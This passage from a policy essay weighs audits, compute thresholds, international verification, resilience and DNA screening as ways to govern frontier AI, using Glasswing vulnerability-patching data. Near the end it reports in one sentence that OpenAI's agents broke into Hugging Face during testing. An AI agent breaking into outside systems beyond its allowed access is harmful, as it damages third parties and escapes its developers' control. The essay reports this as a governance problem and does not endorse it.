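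OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks for federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's is specific about overriding state laws but much vaguer about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who will do the assessments. An audit can't work without these, and the paper notes that most of them do not yet exist. Anthropic's framework, which appeared eight days later, proposed tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic also supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, so its plan is closer to approval than to an ordinary audit.

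The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill that its drafters rewrote in November 2026, brought a power of suspension into the debate. This power would make audits much more useful, because an official could act on a bad report before harm occurred. It would need a clear standard, which the order against Fable 5 lacked, and it would work only on models that the developer still controls.

State legislators have taken up audits too, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 was a voluntary scheme much like Scherer's. The state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI systems, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits, but nobody could stop an uncertified model. Developers could choose their certifier, so each certifier would have a reason to be a little more lenient than the others. The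 attorney general could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over its auditors and false reports were still common.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct to the agency. A register would help a regulator assign auditors or repeat their work, but by itself it would probably achieve little, as Gujarat's auditors also had official certificates.

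### Developers outside the threshold or the country

A spending threshold misses developers that reach the same ability more cheaply. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to develop today, and the cost falls threefold a year, which is how fast the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by one estimate. After two years, a company could develop it for about $110 million, far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. They expect this, and write that if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer". They think a second set of company rules might work while there are few such developers. After that, they think governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but they worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt that the limits would work for long without close international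 cooperation.

Lowering the threshold would subject more developers to audits, but an audit would take up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. A $2 million audit is 0.2% of a $1 billion research budget but 40% of a $5 million one. Small developers would either stop work or, as some employers in New York may have done, decide that the law didn't apply to them.

Foreign developers are a separate problem because auditors may be unable to inspect them, even when they are large and well known. An American auditor can't insist on seeing Moonshot's records in Beijing. A government can make an audit a condition of selling in its market, but, like the European Commission's questions, that puts little pressure on a company that gives its model away.

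Auditors can test published weights more easily than secret ones, because they need no permission to download a model, fine-tune it and see what it can do. AISI and CAISI have both tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for hacking ability. But auditors can't get the other information that a company audit would cover, such as how the developer trained the model, what its own tests found and what it is working on next. They also can't test an open model before its release unless the developer lets them, and after release nobody can recall the model if an audit finds problems.

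Audits of the leading companies can still help in a limited way. Auditors can check whether a developer protects its weights from theft and looks for customers who are distilling its models, both of which affect how quickly others catch up. They can also warn a government about a capability before it spreads, if they visit often enough. With annual audits, an average of six months would pass between the appearance of a new capability and the next visit. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so the capability might already be available to download by then.

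## Regulating use and preparing for the spread of AI

An audit can reveal that a dangerous capability is about to spread, but this helps only if somebody prepares for the spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observe that controlling development becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They recommend that societies adapt to advanced AI as well as try to control it. Other writers would give up most attempts to control development and instead regulate how people use AI and prepare for a time when almost anyone can get a capable model.

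### Rules on use

A rule on use applies to the bank, hospital or employer that relies on an AI system, whoever built it. If the law makes a bank explain why it refused a loan, the bank has the same duty whether it uses a leading model or a free one its own staff fine-tuned. The bank's regulator already knows the bank, has power over it, and can judge one kind of decision instead of everything a general-purpose model might do. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) favours such rules for each sector and argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons distract from them.

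Such rules still need careful drafting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2023 that licensing could not last, warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that a law labelling all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" treats a program that decides claims the same as one that only reads scanned forms.

### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin accepts rules on use within a country but objects to controlling the development of the most capable systems. He thinks people who talk about "regulating AI" in general make such control look as practical as regulating banks. He sees three obstacles to it, which he calls verification, self-interest and beneficial applications.

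Verification means checking whether other countries are keeping their promises. Koonin ranks three technologies by how much an outsider can detect.

| Technology | What gives a project away |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enrichment plants, reactors and tests, which satellites, seismometers and air samples can reveal |
| Biological weapons | Orders for dangerous DNA, large trials on animals or people, a vaccination campaign before an attack |
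| AI | Nothing distinctive, in Koonin's view |

International nuclear inspectors can visit buildings and count materials. Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded them for a time, but the system has worked reasonably well. Koonin argues that a data centre training a language model differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather, and that anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds. For AI, he writes, "the bedroom (or a bunker) is a plausible laboratory". He adds that AI is also making biological weapons harder to detect, because it can help design sequences that aren't on any list of known dangers.

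Koonin argues that governments act out of self-interest and keep agreements only while the burden is small. He cites the climate treaties, under which countries missed or revised their targets because the costs fell immediately on identifiable industries, while the benefits were distant and shared. Limits on AI would also reduce a country's military power. He expects democracies to comply in public view, while authoritarian states could cheat in secret.

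This is a strong argument against a general limit on AI progress. But a government may want some restraint out of self-interest, since an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help would also harm the country that trained the model. Koonin allows for this and supports narrow agreements on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, AI attacks against nuclear command systems, and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

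The third obstacle is that AI is useful to so many people. Most countries gave up little when they agreed not to build nuclear weapons. A long halt to AI development would deprive patients of better diagnosis and farmers of better harvests, and Koonin doubts that any elected government could keep it up. This argument is much weaker against short delays, because an oncologist loses very little if a company waits five months before releasing a model that is unusually good at hacking.

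### What a government can see

Koonin's claim about verification is right for small projects and mostly wrong for the largest. His example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cluster. Covenant-72B, a model of about that size, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10^15 operations per second each, a thousand H100s would need:

4.8 × 10^23 / (1,000 × 10^15) = 480,000 seconds, or about five and a half days

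A job that size would hardly stand out among a cloud company's other business. But the same thousand chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which xAI passed with Grok-3 in early 2025. Finishing in three months would take about 13,000 chips running at full speed, and many more in practice. That many chips need large buildings and power supplies, which is why Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable.

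An outsider who finds such a site still can't tell what its owner is computing. Enrichment plants pose the same problem, because they can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and inspectors find out which by going inside. They could do the same at a data centre if the host government let them in. For training leading models, AI is therefore closer to the nuclear end of Koonin's scale than he allows.

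Most developers a few months behind the leaders are well-known Chinese companies, so they are also visible, but foreign inspectors would need China's consent. Koonin is entirely right about fine-tuning, building agents and copying weights. Copying weights matters most, because even a perfectly monitored training run produces a file that someone could copy and take away unnoticed.

### Resilience and the adaptation buffer

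Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Like approval schemes, resilience measures come before the harm, but they strengthen possible targets instead of restricting developers. Examples include early warning systems, better software defences, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

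They contrast this with nonproliferation, their word for limiting who can get powerful AI. A single leaked file or cheaper training method could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defences. They also support open models and competition between developers, but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if anyone built one.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why limits on access become harder to maintain over time. As with compute thresholds, monitoring the leading developers remains practical, but keeping criminals from getting AI with a given capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, requires monitoring more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot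 of land became a suspect.

Toner proposes to treat the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of a clear warning

Preparation succeeds if it takes less time than the buffer between the warning and wide availability. A government can lengthen the buffer by getting the warning earlier or by delaying wide availability. If tests gave warning three months before release and open-weight models followed five months after release, defenders would have eight months to prepare.

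### Patching software before attackers catch up

Software security is the best test of this idea so far, because defenders had a head start in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws.

After a model finds a software flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the people who maintain the software. They have to write a patch, and everyone who runs the software remains vulnerable until they install it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

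Finding software flaws has become cheap. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenAI in October used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers. The model produced 948 working attacks for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 each. The attacks would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it.

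Fixing software flaws is still expensive. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (2026) cites an IBM and Red Hat estimate that if a flaw in a common Java tool affected 285,000 applications and each owner fixed it separately, the work would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million. That is only 20 hours and $2,500 per application, but each owner would have to find the time.

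The Glasswing figures show that maintainers patch flaws more slowly than the model finds them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 that it or others rated as serious, and they had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

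By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 and Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since early September the total had grown by nearly 12,000, but the ledger had recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, calls this a failure.

The ledger probably undercounts fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) points out that in September the ledger listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. The totals also leave out flaws that partners found in their own products, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Many of the findings are not flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 findings and rejected 19.

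Checking is therefore a large part of the delay. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. If reviewers began when the project launched six months earlier, the other 23,000 would take them almost two more years at the same pace. Anthropic has since let maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves much of the work to people who were already overloaded.

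Whether a security fix gets installed depends heavily on who is responsible for installing it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 websites after the October release of a fix for a serious flaw. Where a hosting company installed updates for its customers, 96% of sites showed the fix within two days. Where owners had to install it themselves, 13% of sites showed it within two days and 23% after two weeks. Some owners may have installed a fix that left the version number unchanged, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference. A few large hosting companies can therefore protect thousands of sites whose owners do nothing.

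### Time needed and time available

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Maintainers write a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | Two weeks on average |
| Organisations patch a flaw that attackers are known to have used | Median of 87 days |
| Attackers first use a serious flaw after its disclosure | Three days on average |
| Open-weight models catch up at hacking | Four to seven months |

The 87-day figure comes from a Moody's study, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The three-day figure comes from the security company Rapid7, which tracked 43 newly exploited flaws in the third quarter of 2026, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Help Net Security, 2026).

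Writing and installing a patch takes very roughly 14 + 87 = 101 days, which just fits into a buffer of four months. But half of the flaws take longer than the median, and the sum leaves out the wait for checking. Times also differ greatly between machines. In Microsoft's data, reported in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, the median is about two weeks for Windows workstations and over a year for some network equipment.

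If the usual lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills was due between early August and early November 2026. By then, Mythos Preview's findings had led to a few hundred recorded fixes in open-source software. The lag was long enough for Mozilla and well-managed websites, but far too short for most volunteers and owners of neglected servers.

So far, attackers have not taken much advantage of this. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only around 200 had appeared on the American government's list of known exploited flaws, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Defenders can therefore concentrate on a small fraction of flaws, but they can't use the list to identify those flaws in advance, because it includes a flaw only after somebody has exploited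 it.

The government can also set deadlines for its own agencies to patch software, but it has no such power over most private owners of computers. In November, it gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is, and refuses or investigates anything suspicious. Screening works whether the customer got the idea from an AI model or a textbook.

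Screening DNA orders leaves gaps. A customer can split a dangerous sequence into pieces and order them from several companies, none of which sees the whole. Benchtop machines also let a laboratory make DNA itself. Screening takes staff time, so a company that skips it can charge less. That is a good reason to make screening compulsory for every company.

Unlike patching, screening does not need millions of people to act. The main industry group already screens orders under a common procedure, but legal requirements are lacking. A 2024 US framework covers only federally funded work. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days. According to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service still could not determine in July 2026 whether they had done so.

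ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to give regulators clear authority over privately funded buyers and benchtop machines. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to write screening rules. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill covers every company selling to American customers and includes tests in which inspectors try to get past the screening. Companies would also have to help detect split orders and could pay up to $750,000 for violations, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill.

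In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for this danger had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. More than a year later, the United States had not settled who must screen. The government was not using the buffer it had, so a longer one would have been little use.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, offers an explanation. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to cooperate for years, while a president can restrict an AI company with one order. Restricting the company also puts the burden on a business the public already blames.

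### Why resilience may not be enough

Some kinds of harm favour the attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software defenders have long had free tools that find flaws far faster than people can, and that these tools helped them more than attackers because they can see their own code. But a defender has to protect every machine, and an attacker needs only one. If a hospital has 200 machines and each independently has a 98% chance of being up to date, the chance that at least one is not is:

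1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

Patching alone won't stop an intruder who gets in that way, though other defences may. Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready is also becoming less reliable. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out an attack from small public clues. Biological threats are harder to defend against, since people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and broad-spectrum antivirals, all of which take years to build up.

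Defenders also need the delay that control provides. Glasswing's partners had a head start only because Anthropic held its model back. Anthropic did so voluntarily, and by June it had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. A less careful developer could have published an equally capable model in April and given defenders no head start.

Finally, rules on use bind only users who can be found. A bank will obey a rule about automated lending, but a rule about AI does little more to deter a thief who uses a downloaded model to break into the bank, because the break-in is already a crime. These rules also don't cover harm during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, before any customer had used the model behind them.

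### Where the two camps agree

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner supports limited delays before powerful abilities become widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. Koonin would require leading American developers to keep records for the government and to secure model weights against theft. On the other side, Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on compute do little about small-scale misuse, which therefore has to be handled through resilience.

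People in both camps therefore support openness about what leading developers find, early access for defenders, and DNA screening. They disagree most about open weights and approval before release. Kapoor and Narayanan would encourage open models because defenders can use them, whereas Toner values the months when the best models stay private. Koonin opposes making developers wait for permission because he thinks countries with less accountability would take the lead.

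Whether to rely on adaptation or strict controls depends largely on which danger people have in mind. Toner says her argument concerns criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, and that she is much less confident adaptation would work against systems more capable than people. Scher and colleagues fear those systems most, so they would accept far stricter controls to stop anyone from building one.
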